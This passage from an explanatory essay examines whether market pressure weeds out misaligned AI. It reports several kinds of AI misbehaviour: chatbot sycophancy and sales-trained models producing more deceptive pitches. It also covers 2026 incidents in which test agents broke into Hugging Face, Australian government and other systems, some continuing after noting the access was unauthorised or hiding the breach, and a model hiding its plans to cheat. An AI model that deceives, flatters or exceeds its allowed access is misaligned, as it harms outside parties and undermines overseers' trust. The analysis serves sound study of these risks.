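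The comparison on general advice has a different weakness, which is that it leaves out answers that took no clear side. For a typical model, that left only 885 of the 3,027 questions, though other ways of counting gave similar results. The tests ran between March and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. One of the tested models was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update that caused the outcry. If it flattered people as much as these figures suggest, most of its users either did not notice or did not mind.

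Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, publishing their analysis plans in advance. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit forum had found them at fault, then read either a supportive or a critical reply. In one of these two, the researchers also told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

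The table shows how the supportive reply changed people's ratings compared with the critical one, in points on scales that run up to 7. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
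| I am willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| The reply was good | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| I trust the adviser's ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| I trust the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
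| I would come back for similar advice | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

In the live chat, participants who talked to the supportive chatbot felt 25 per cent more in the right, were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship and were 13 per cent more willing to use the chatbot again. The effects were much larger in imagined disputes, so the live results are the better guide to ordinary use. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support.

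People often could not tell that a chatbot was flattering them. In an example from Stanford University (2026), someone asked a model about having pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship, though it did not say the behaviour was right. Participants frequently called the supportive chatbots objective or fair, and those who thought their adviser was more objective were more strongly influenced. Telling people that advice came from an AI reduced their trust in it but not its influence on them.

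The experiments lacked a neutral adviser. The critical chatbot in the live chat had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case their being less willing to apologise was not a harm. The results also show only that people prefer flattery to condemnation, not that they prefer it to balanced advice. Even that preference was modest. If 0.61 points is a 13 per cent increase, participants rated their willingness to return to the condemning chatbot at about 4.7 out of 7.

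Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, but users may tire of flattery after a hundred conversations. OpenAI's A/B tests partly fill this gap because they recorded whether users actually returned, and their results also favoured the flattering version. Neither study followed users long enough to show whether they eventually learn to distrust flattery.

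*Science* published an exchange about the paper in July 2026. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University agreed that training on users' preferences predictably produces sycophancy, but questioned the human comparison. Meng objected that popular online comments and expert answers may not resemble real social life, where people flatter each other too (quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Simanaitis, 2026). In a response with the same title as Meng's, Cheng and colleagues (2026) accepted that no single comparison is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and much else. They had chosen to compare AI with people who had no stake in the dispute, and got similar results with paid online workers. They left open whether AI flatters people more than their friends do.

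Meng's objection applies to the claim that AI is more flattering than people, but not to the experiments, which compared one chatbot with another. Meng also suggested that reducing sycophancy could make AI seem less empathetic and useful, which would give developers a commercial reason to keep it sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. That is plausible for mild flattery, but users sometimes reject flattery once they recognise it, as they did after GPT-4o's flattering update.

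### What happens when developers train for sales

Developers could also train models directly on what sells. *Moloch's Bargain*, by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University, simulated this for advertising, elections and social media, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

In the advertising test, a model read an electronic product's description from Amazon and wrote competing sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played twenty customers with different biographies, each of whom commented on two pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the pitch-writing model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The election and social media tests worked the same way, with candidates' biographies and news articles in place of product descriptions.

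El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles. In the table, a gain of 5 means the trained model won 55 per cent of contests against the original. The other columns show the percentage of messages that GPT-4o judged misleading or false.

| Model and training | Gain in sales contests | Misleading sales pitches, before and after | Gain in social media contests | Posts with disinformation, before and after |
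|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 0.08 | 0.91 → 1.43 | 5.44 | 1.66 → 3.97 |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 0.52 | 0.91 → 1.27 | 7.51 | 1.66 → 4.79 |
| Llama, choices only | 6.26 | 2.28 → 2.41 | 2.82 | 7.78 → 6.64 |
| Llama, choices and comments | 5.93 | 2.28 → 2.60 | 2.43 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

According to the paper's abstract, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. These figures seem to come from different training methods. When Llama was trained on choices only, sales rose by 6.3 per cent and misleading pitches by 5.7 per cent. When it also learned from comments, sales rose by 5.9 per cent and misleading pitches by 14 per cent. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Llama's votes rose by 4.87 per cent, and its disinformation rose from 5.08 to 6.41 per cent.

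The 14 per cent rise is only about three extra misleading pitches in every thousand. Even if each one turned an even contest into a certain win, they would account for less than 0.2 of the 5.9 percentage point gain in sales. Nearly all the extra sales must have come from something else, such as better writing. Qwen's misleading pitches increased by a larger percentage, but its sales hardly rose.

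The increase in Llama's misleading pitches is also uncertain. In two of the grader's three checks, the rate was 2.54 per cent both before and after this training. The evidence is stronger for a second simulated audience, which El and Zou described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. With that audience, the same training raised the rate from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent, and all three checks showed an increase. But disinformation in the election test did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

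Social media provides the clearest example of competition coinciding with misalignment. Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled as its posts became more popular. In one case the trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article gave the toll as at least 78. Popularity did not always require more disinformation, since Llama also became more popular while its disinformation fell by 15 to 29 per cent.

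El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people, using a Llama model trained on simulated customers' choices and comments. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, which is very unlikely to be chance. This is good evidence that this training can improve sales to real customers. Very few of the pitches were misleading, so the result is not evidence that people prefer misleading pitches.

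The customers in these tests had little opportunity to punish a lie because they saw only the competing messages, not the facts given to the model. One pitch said a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. If the claim was false, a real buyer could find out when the case arrived, return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise invented claims. Such penalties would work better for watch cases than for news posts, which readers seldom check.

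### Who checks and who enjoys

Business customers are the most likely to punish flaws that cost them money and that their own checks reveal. A software company can test a model's code on examples the model has never seen, and tools such as Cursor let programmers switch models in seconds. Consumers can also punish flaws when checking is easy. They will abandon a chatbot that gives wrong train times, and some will publicly ridicule a chatbot's absurd praise. But few people seek a second opinion on advice that pleases them.

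Businesses do not always want accuracy, however. A manager may enjoy hearing that a weak plan is brilliant. A company that earns money from the time people spend in its app may want a flattering model because its users like one. A retailer may be satisfied with an AI system that exaggerates, at least until customers start returning goods.

A developer's incentive therefore depends on who pays it. Suppose that customers who dislike flattery provide a share *b* of its revenue and would spend a fraction *x* more if it were gone, while the other customers would spend a fraction *y* less. Removing the flattery raises revenue only if

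*bx* > (1 − *b*)*y*.

If both fractions are 3 per cent, a developer that earns 80 per cent of its revenue from the first group gains 1.8 per cent by removing the flattery, while one that earns 40 per cent from that group loses 0.6 per cent.

A developer can avoid this choice by selling different behaviour to different customers. OpenAI now lets ChatGPT users choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". This helps people who want criticism, because they no longer have to put up with a style that others prefer. But people who want to hear that they are right can choose a chatbot that tells them so, and its developer has little competitive reason to stop them.

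## Who pays when an AI system is misaligned?

When a chatbot wrongly assures someone that they were right in a quarrel, the friend who never gets an apology is harmed too. The argument that the market will weed out misaligned AI systems depends on the buyer bearing most of the harm. When other people bear it, buyers have little reason to switch, just as drivers had little reason to give up leaded petrol.

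### A dishonest employee or carbon emissions?

In 2022, two commenters debated this on an essay about AI and long-term strategy by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. One, a pessimist, expected society to handle misaligned AI even worse than climate change. Scientists have measured warming for decades, yet major polluters still reject the evidence and some companies adopt measures that only look green. The pessimist thought convincing evidence would arrive later for AI, useless remedies would be harder to tell from real ones, and AI would be worth more money than fossil fuels.

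The other commenter, who was more optimistic, replied that climate change is hard to stop because the people who emit carbon bear almost none of the damage. The optimist would have accepted the comparison if this were also true of misaligned AI, but thought a company with a misaligned AI was more like one with a dishonest employee, shoddy accounts or engineers who secretly cut corners. Companies spend money to prevent these problems because they can be very costly. On this view, businesses will act once misalignment reduces their profits, which should happen well before any AI system can cause a catastrophe.

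The pessimist expected companies to act, but to choose the quickest remedy. If AI systems falsified accounts, developers would penalise the fraud they found, and regulators might require everyone to use the same training. As in Karnofsky's story, some systems would only learn to hide their fraud, and companies would let AI run more of the economy. The pessimist compared this to the overuse of antibiotics. A patient who takes them may well recover sooner, but each course gives resistant bacteria another chance to spread, and eventually the drugs work less well for everybody.

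Antibiotics are the more useful comparison because they can cure a patient and still leave resistant bacteria that infect others. Similarly, a company can pay for a problem, fix the part it sees and still leave a danger for others. This depends on the problem being easier to hide than to solve. In an OpenAI experiment, a model learned to leave its plans to cheat out of its notes, which shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

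Neither comparison quite fits the way companies buy AI. An employer who dismisses a dishonest employee is rid of the problem, but thousands of companies may use copies of the same model. A customer who investigates a flaw in it pays the whole cost, but all the others share the benefit, so each has less reason to investigate than an employer would. But the handful of developers who train the leading models could agree on restraint far more easily than the millions of patients who take antibiotics, if the developers' rivalry and competition law allowed it.

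### Four kinds of harm

Suppose that a company's AI system is expected to do harm worth *H*, that preventing the harm would cost *k*, and that the company bears a share *a* of it. The company has a financial reason to prevent the harm only if

*aH* > *k*,

although prevention is worthwhile for everyone taken together whenever *H* > *k*. If the harm is $1 million and prevention costs $100,000, the company acts only if it bears more than a tenth of the harm.

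| Harm | Example | Who bears it | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor work | A program that passes its tests but fails later | Mostly the business that ordered it | Dishonest employee |
| Harm to the user | Flattery that makes a dispute or a delusion worse | The user, and often friends and family | Neither fits well |
| Harm to strangers | An agent that breaks into another company's computers | Mostly the other company | Carbon emissions |
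| Shared catastrophic risk | People losing control of AI systems that run much of the economy | Everyone, including the developer | Antibiotic overuse |

When an AI system does poor work, *a* is close to 1, so the optimist is right about the incentive, though the business still has to notice the fault. When AI harms its user, the buyer and the victim are often the same person, but the harm affects the developer only through lost customers or lawsuits. When AI harms strangers, *a* can be close to zero unless a court or regulator raises it.

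A developer would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, but a company cannot lose more than it has. A developer worth $1 trillion would lose $1 trillion whether an accident did $2 trillion of damage or $20 trillion, so its share of the damage would fall from a half to a twentieth. Pinter has modelled this kind of shared risk. The managers' own lives might also be at stake, but each may reason that a rival would take the same risk anyway.

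### The agents that left their test environments

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. The largest incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, whose platform lets developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking a difficult cybersecurity test in July looked for the answers elsewhere, broke into Hugging Face's systems, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also breached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs (Nolan, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, 2026). The agents were reward hacking, but the break-ins did not improve their scores.

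OpenAI's agents entered Australian government websites in June, including a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents did not reach individual medical records, but officials did not learn of the breaches for almost three months.

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems. In the most serious case, a model reached several hundred rows of a company's data. Another incident affected 15 computers, including one at a security company that the model had no information about. The first two organisations Anthropic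 reached had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which Muncaster (2026) covers in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google confirmed this on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Irregular, the company running the tests, says it notified the relevant developers in late July.

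It is debatable how many of these incidents involved misalignment. Anthropic regards its own as closer to operational failures, because it had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. A model that believes it is attacking a simulation is doing what its developer asked. But Claude Opus 4.7, one of these models, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and this did not make it stop. A newer Claude model and Gemini did stop when they realised that their targets were real. OpenAI's is a clearer case of misalignment, because its agents communicated through channels they had no permission to use, and some continued after noting that the attack was probably unauthorised.

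| Developer | Outsiders affected | Cost to the developer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face, a Modal Labs customer and other services | A breach of its own network, a long investigation and delayed training | New safeguards and a lawsuit |
| OpenAI, June | Australian government agencies | Money for cyber defences and a local task force | A public apology and questions from an Australian inquiry |
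| Anthropic | Three organisations, with a fourth case disclosed later | A halt to its cybersecurity tests and a review of past ones | Help for the organisations and plans for an outside review |
| Google | Three companies | Not disclosed | Contact with the companies and changes to the tests |

### Who bore the cost?

OpenAI bore some of the cost, as the optimist would expect. Its agents had also broken into its own systems, and some tried to hide this, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). By early August the company had spent 3 million hours of computing time on the investigation. Experts interviewed for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued that time at between $4 million and $15 million, although OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget. OpenAI also paused part of the training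 of its next models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. These delays probably cost much more than the computing time.

Hugging Face had to contain an attack it had done nothing to provoke. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that a start-up of about 200 people did not necessarily have the legal resources, or the will, to sue (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). He asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence work. OpenAI said it was helping with the forensic investigation, but eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* found no public commitment to either request.

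A victim that cannot afford to sue, or never notices the break-in, adds nothing to the developer's costs. The first lawsuit over the incident came from a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It asks a Californian court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without permission, and does not seek damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the case has no merit. Governments have more power to demand answers. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to the inquiry that its first responses "fell short". The European Commission plans to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters.

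Before the incidents, developers had protected their customers better than they had protected strangers. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. Both companies had switched such safeguards off for a legitimate reason, to measure everything the models could do. But that does not explain why OpenAI did not monitor these tests when it already monitored much of its training and internal coding. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

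OpenAI's first repair was the kind of quick fix the pessimist had predicted. One of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July did not know how serious the problem was. They closed the route they had found, rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had found other ways out.

The company did far more after the agents harmed another firm and the public found out. It isolated its tests more strictly, required monitoring for its most capable models, and began rewarding models that stop safely when a task is impossible. These measures go well beyond the token response the pessimist expected even after a blatant warning, and they support the optimist's view that companies act when misalignment becomes expensive. But Karnofsky's objection about falling complaint rates would also apply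 to any later fall in incidents.

### Did customers or investors react?

OpenAI says the July incident did not affect customer data or its products, so customers had no direct loss to react to. Those who objected on principle had few alternatives. By September, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all broken into outside systems during tests, so switching between these companies would not have punished carelessness.

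The attack did lead at least one organisation to switch AI tools, but it switched because safeguards blocked its investigation. When Hugging Face tried to analyse what the agents had done, commercial AI tools refused to process the code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. According to TechSpot, the company instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to review more than 17,000 actions. Safeguards that protect other people can make a product less useful to the honest customers who decide whether to buy it.

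Revenue figures are a poor way to detect a customer backlash in a market growing this fast. If a developer's sales would have risen by 12 per cent in a quarter and a scandal cuts them by 2 per cent, sales still rise by almost 10 per cent. In December Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating. Some customers may have left because of the incidents, but stronger competition could also have slowed growth. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare customers who knew about the incidents with similar customers who did not, or developers that had incidents with similar developers that had none.

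OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in July, so the affair could not lower its share price. Forlini predicted that OpenAI's handling of the affair would affect what investors would pay when the company went public. Alphabet, which owns Google, does have publicly traded shares, but it has so many other sources of income that even a serious loss of trust in Gemini might barely affect their price.

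Anthropic's offer price in a flotation would not reveal how much the incidents affected the company's value. Anthropic had disclosed all four cases by September, when it was still preparing to go public. Any offer price would already reflect them, and nobody could observe what investors would have paid without them.

Mitchell and Maloney could measure how far airlines' shares fell after pilot-error crashes because those shares were already trading. A company that first sells shares after its disclosures has no earlier price for comparison.

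A share price also measures only what shareholders expect to gain or lose. If an agent does $50 million of damage to strangers and the developer never has to pay, even a perfectly informed investor would have no reason to sell. One would therefore expect a small price reaction whether the harm was minor or was serious but fell on other people.

Investors are unlikely to react strongly in any case, because the sums at stake are so large. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars. Even the highest estimate of the cost of OpenAI's investigation, $15 million, is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of $2 trillion. Mills also reports that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and that developers must keep ahead of competitors to profit from it.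 Investors who expect that profit have much more to lose from a long delay than from another investigation of the same size.

### The dangerous valley

If developers prevent only the harm that falls on them, a partly aligned AI system can be more dangerous to society than a badly misaligned one. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the dangerous valley problem in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. A developer will not release a system that is very likely to cause a disaster, because the disaster would hurt the developer too. Once alignment work has reduced the risk far enough, release becomes profitable, but the remaining risk may still be too high for everyone else.

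Suppose that releasing a system earns its developer *B* and benefits everyone else by *S*. With probability *p* it causes an accident that costs the developer *D* and costs the world as a whole, including the developer, *H*. The developer gains on average from releasing it if

*p* < *B*/*D*,

but society gains only if

*p* < (*B* + *S*)/*H*.

If *B*/*D* is the larger of the two limits, the valley is the range of risk between them. For example, suppose *B* is $10 billion, *S* is $30 billion, *D* is $100 billion and *H* is $4 trillion. The developer will release the system if the chance of an accident is below 10 per cent, but society benefits only if that chance is below 1 per cent.

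| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected gain from release | Does it release the system? | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$10 billion | No | 0 |
| 5% | +$5 billion | Yes | −$160 billion |
| 0.5% | +$9.5 billion | Yes | +$20 billion |

Alignment work that reduces the risk from 20 to 5 per cent leaves society $160 billion worse off on average, because the developer now releases the system. Reducing the risk further, to 0.5 per cent, would make the release worthwhile for everyone. But it would add only $4.5 billion to the developer's expected gain, so the developer won't pay more than that for the extra work.

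Customers can unintentionally encourage developers to sell AI systems that work well for their users but are still dangerous to other people. They refuse an agent that often wrecks their files, so the developer makes it more reliable until they buy it. If the remaining danger is mainly to strangers, customers then have little reason to demand further improvement. The market has filtered out the worst systems, as Hanson and LeCun would predict, but has not produced one that is safe enough for everyone else.

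The valley exists only if the developer's share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit. In the example, it bears a fortieth of the harm and receives a quarter of the benefit. But companies often capture only a small part of the value of what they sell. If everyone else gained $390 billion instead of $30 billion, both limits would be 10 per cent and the valley would disappear. If others gained even more, the developer would hold back systems that would make society better off. The argument is therefore much stronger for catastrophic risks, where the harm to outsiders could exceed any plausible benefit, than for everyday faults such as sloppy code.

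Guest and colleagues assume for simplicity that the developer knows the risk fairly accurately, but note that it could also enter the valley by mistake. A developer that takes falling complaints as proof of safety might put the chance of an accident at 0.5 per cent when it is 5 per cent. They also warned in 2023 that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous during training or limited use, before its developer decides whether to release it. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents confirmed this, because the main model behind the attack was one that OpenAI never intended to sell.

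Guest and colleagues suggest that governments could license risky systems, so the developer would no longer make the final decision. They also propose a windfall clause, under which developers would give up part of any exceptionally large profit. If the developer in the example kept only $4 billion of its $10 billion, it would release the system only when the risk was below 4 per cent. The valley would be narrower, but a system with a 2 per cent chance of causing a $4 trillion accident would still go on sale.

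## What do economic models predict about selection among AI systems?

The dangerous valley depends on what a developer decides to release. Economists and computer scientists have recently built models in which the AI systems also make choices, or compete with one another for users and resources. These models are highly simplified and mostly use invented numbers, but they are useful because building one requires specifying exactly who selects and what they can see.

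### How prices could restrain a misaligned agent

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that produce goods with workers and AI. Each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some of it for the work its owner wants and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as gaming tests. The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot control how it uses the capacity.

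The agent wants two things, profit for the firm and a high score on the unauthorised task. It might want profit because the firm's revenue pays for its computing. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before, so the agent diverts capacity until another unit would cost it as much in expected profit as it would gain in score. This happens when

*m*(*X*) · Π*ₐ* = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*).

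The left side is what the agent gives up by diverting one more unit, and the right side is what it gains. The symbols mean the following:

- Π*ₐ* is the marginal profit, the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity.
- *X* is the total capacity that agents at all firms divert.
- *m*(*X*) is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy. Without that risk it equals 1.
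- *ψ* (psi) is the weight the agent puts on its score.
- *b* is the capacity the agent diverts, and *b*₀ is a constant that sets how quickly the gain from diversion falls.

Suppose that *ψ* = 2, *b*₀ = 1 and the marginal profit is fixed at 0.5. With no common risk, *m* = 1, so 0.5 = 2/(1 + *b*) and the agent diverts 3 units. Now suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that everyone loses half their income. People can then expect to keep 80 per cent of profits, so *m* = 0.8. The left side of the equation falls to 0.4, and the agent diverts 4 units.

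In a real economy the marginal profit would not stay fixed. When agents divert more, useful AI work becomes scarcer. Firms then need fewer workers, so wages fall, which makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Pinter calls this effect price discipline. Suppose that the agent in the example has 10 units of capacity and the marginal profit is 3.5/*a*, which is 0.5 when 7 units are useful. The same fall in *m* now raises diversion from 3 to only about 3.6, because the marginal profit rises to about 0.55.

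Prices restrain diversion in this model but don't necessarily end it. The agent diverts nothing only if the expected marginal profit is at least *ψ*/*b*₀ when all its capacity goes to useful work. In the example, this threshold is 2, four times the fixed marginal profit of 0.5. Market pressure can also suppress misaligned behaviour without removing the aim behind it. An agent with a smaller *ψ* might divert nothing and still want the score, so its owner would see perfect behaviour until useful work became less profitable.

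This mechanism differs from the one Hanson and Barnett rely on, because nobody in the model stops buying a bad product. Pinter leaves the choice between rival AI suppliers to future work. Price discipline also works only on an agent that wants its firm to make money. An agent that didn't would divert everything, whatever happened to prices.

### How shared risk can produce two outcomes

Diversion at one firm can harm others, as OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face. Pinter assumes that the probability of a common loss is

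*q*(*X*) = 1 − *e*^(−*ξX*),

where *ξ* (xi) measures how dangerous diversion is. If a fraction *ρ* (rho) of income survives the loss, people can expect to keep *m* = 1 − (1 − *ρ*)*q* of their profits.

The loss reduces profits but not the agent's score. A coding agent that passed its test yesterday, for example, has already received its reward. A higher risk of loss therefore makes useful work less attractive to every agent, so agents divert more, which raises the risk further. This feedback would disappear if a loss reduced the score in the same proportion as profit.

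When the feedback is strong, the same economy can settle at different levels of diversion. Pinter gives an example in which a common loss destroys 99 per cent of income. The table shows the example's three equilibria. The probabilities of a loss come from the formula above, using Pinter's value of *ξ* = 5.

| Capacity diverted | Probability of a common loss | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
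| 3% | 14% | Diversion returns to this level |
| 35% | 83% | Diversion moves away from this level |
| 87% | 99% | Diversion returns to this level |

The agents are equally misaligned in all three cases. If each agent expects the others to divert little, profits are fairly safe and worth pursuing. If each expects the others to divert a lot, it pursues its score instead, because the profits will probably be lost anyway.

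The bad outcome may be hard to leave. In the example, it is the only possible outcome once *ψ* exceeds about 0.027, but it remains possible until *ψ* falls below about 0.017. Pinter does not model how an economy moves between outcomes. But if an economy stayed in the bad outcome for as long as that outcome remained possible, making its agents slightly less misaligned would not get it out.

A disaster can also make AI agents behave better for a while. In a multi-period version of the model, a loss of 20 per cent of income leaves households with less to invest, so AI capacity shrinks by a fifth. Useful work becomes scarcer and more valuable, agents divert less, and the probability of another loss falls from 4.9 to 3.0 per cent. If no further losses occur, households rebuild the capacity, and diversion and risk rise again.

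### Do firms spend enough on checking?

In one version of the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for code that doesn't work. Less diversion makes everyone safer, so one might expect each firm to verify too little.

Pinter finds that this isn't necessarily so. When all firms verify more, they produce more and compete for the same workers, so wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly offsets the reduction in diversion. Without common risk, society would gain if every firm verified slightly less. With common risk, verifying slightly less could make society better or worse off.

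Pinter's result about how firms divide their budgets is clearer. If all firms moved a little money from AI capacity to verification, output would barely change at first, while diversion and the risk of a common loss would fall. Firms do not do this on their own because each ignores its effect on the risk to others. For similar reasons, firms in the basic model buy too much AI capacity, about 16 per cent more than is best in one example. With two industries, firms can instead buy too little. If device makers use more AI, software becomes relatively scarce and valuable, and software agents may go back to useful work.

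It is unclear whether concentration among AI suppliers would help. A single system directing the agents at many firms would give more weight to the risk they share, but it would also consider the savings to its client firms when diversion lowers wages.

### Parameter values from language models

Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert across an economy, so Pinter asked four language models for plausible values. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each gave three assessments of 10,000 imaginary software firms over one year. They estimated how much agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10 per cent of capacity, and how much income would remain after such a loss.

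Under the central estimates, the model has only one equilibrium, in which agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity. The probability of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent a year. Feedback from shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

The low level of diversion is hardly a finding, because it mostly reflects the estimates that the language models supplied. For diversion without common risk, Pinter got estimates of 1 to 2 per cent from Claude and GPT, and 4 to 6.5 per cent from Gemini and Grok. The more useful result is that shared risk makes diversion very little worse if it is that low, though even this depends on the less certain estimates. Two of the 36 scenarios the language models supplied imply that a common loss is more likely than not, with probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent.

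### One user and several misaligned models

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025, revised in 2026), Natalie Collina and colleagues do let users choose among providers. They show that differently misaligned models can together replace an aligned one, even when the user's goal is not an exact mixture of the providers' goals. Suppose all goals are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and some weighted average of the providers' goals, plus a constant, always stays within *ε* (epsilon) of the user's. In the basic version of the result, the user then does at most 2*ε* worse than with a perfectly aligned model.

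In their example, a doctor consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's goal combines the patient's recovery with a bias towards its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two drugs, and each model adds 0.2 to the value of its sponsor's drug. The average of the two goals then adds 0.1 to the value of both drugs, so it ranks them exactly as the doctor would.

The proof relies on each company's option to be honest. Any company could give the doctor all the information its model has, and she would then choose the best treatment, whichever company had told her. In equilibrium, no company can do better by changing its model's output, so none would gain from this honesty. Since the average of the companies' goals matches the doctor's own goal, she would not gain either, so she is already doing as well as she would with an honest adviser.

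This argument fails if all the models share a flaw. Suppose none of them favours a brand, but all overrate drugs by 0.2 compared with no treatment. Every weighted average then overrates drugs by 0.2. The best constant halves the largest error, leaving *ε* = 0.1, so the doctor could do up to 0.2 worse than with an aligned model. Adding more models with the same flaw doesn't help, and no company wants to point out when a patient would be slightly better off without any drug.

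Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all aim for the user's goal but miss it at random, so their errors tend to cancel out. The table shows how much this helps if each model's typical error is 0.2, and how much less it helps if half of the variance in those errors comes from a flaw that all the models share.

| Models averaged | Typical error if all errors are independent | Typical error if half the variance is shared |
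|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Developers use similar data and training methods, so some of their errors are probably shared.

Experiments support the idea that a mixture of models can match a person better than any single model does. In one, a language model with a particular prompt stood in for the user, and up to 100 rewordings of that prompt stood in for misaligned models. The best mixture of rewordings agreed with the original much more closely than any one of them did. This test was rather favourable, because every rewording kept the core intent of the original. More convincingly, mixtures of models also matched real people's answers to opinion surveys better than single models did on a wide range of questions.

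The theory requires a user who knows in advance how each model responds and accounts for its bias when she interprets its advice. In another version, she tests every model, works out how much each would benefit her, and uses only the best. A user could do this for code that runs or fails within minutes, but not for strategic advice or other credence goods, whose quality she can't judge even after using them.

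### Selection among agents that can expand

Developers copy and modify successful AI systems and drop unsuccessful ones, so the systems are subject to something like natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued informally in 2023 that competition among developers can favour systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources. Recent economic models make this kind of argument more precise.

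*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) describes a hypothetical future in which AI agents make most decisions about production and humans no longer control them. The agents run farms that grow either hops or barley, and must trade with each other to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in acquiring more farms.

Sharing slows expansion. An agent that gives half its beer to humans invests only half as much as a selfish agent with the same output. If new farms replace all the old ones each round, in proportion to investment, the ratio of selfish to sharing farms doubles every round. Starting from one farm in 100, selfish farms become the majority after seven rounds.

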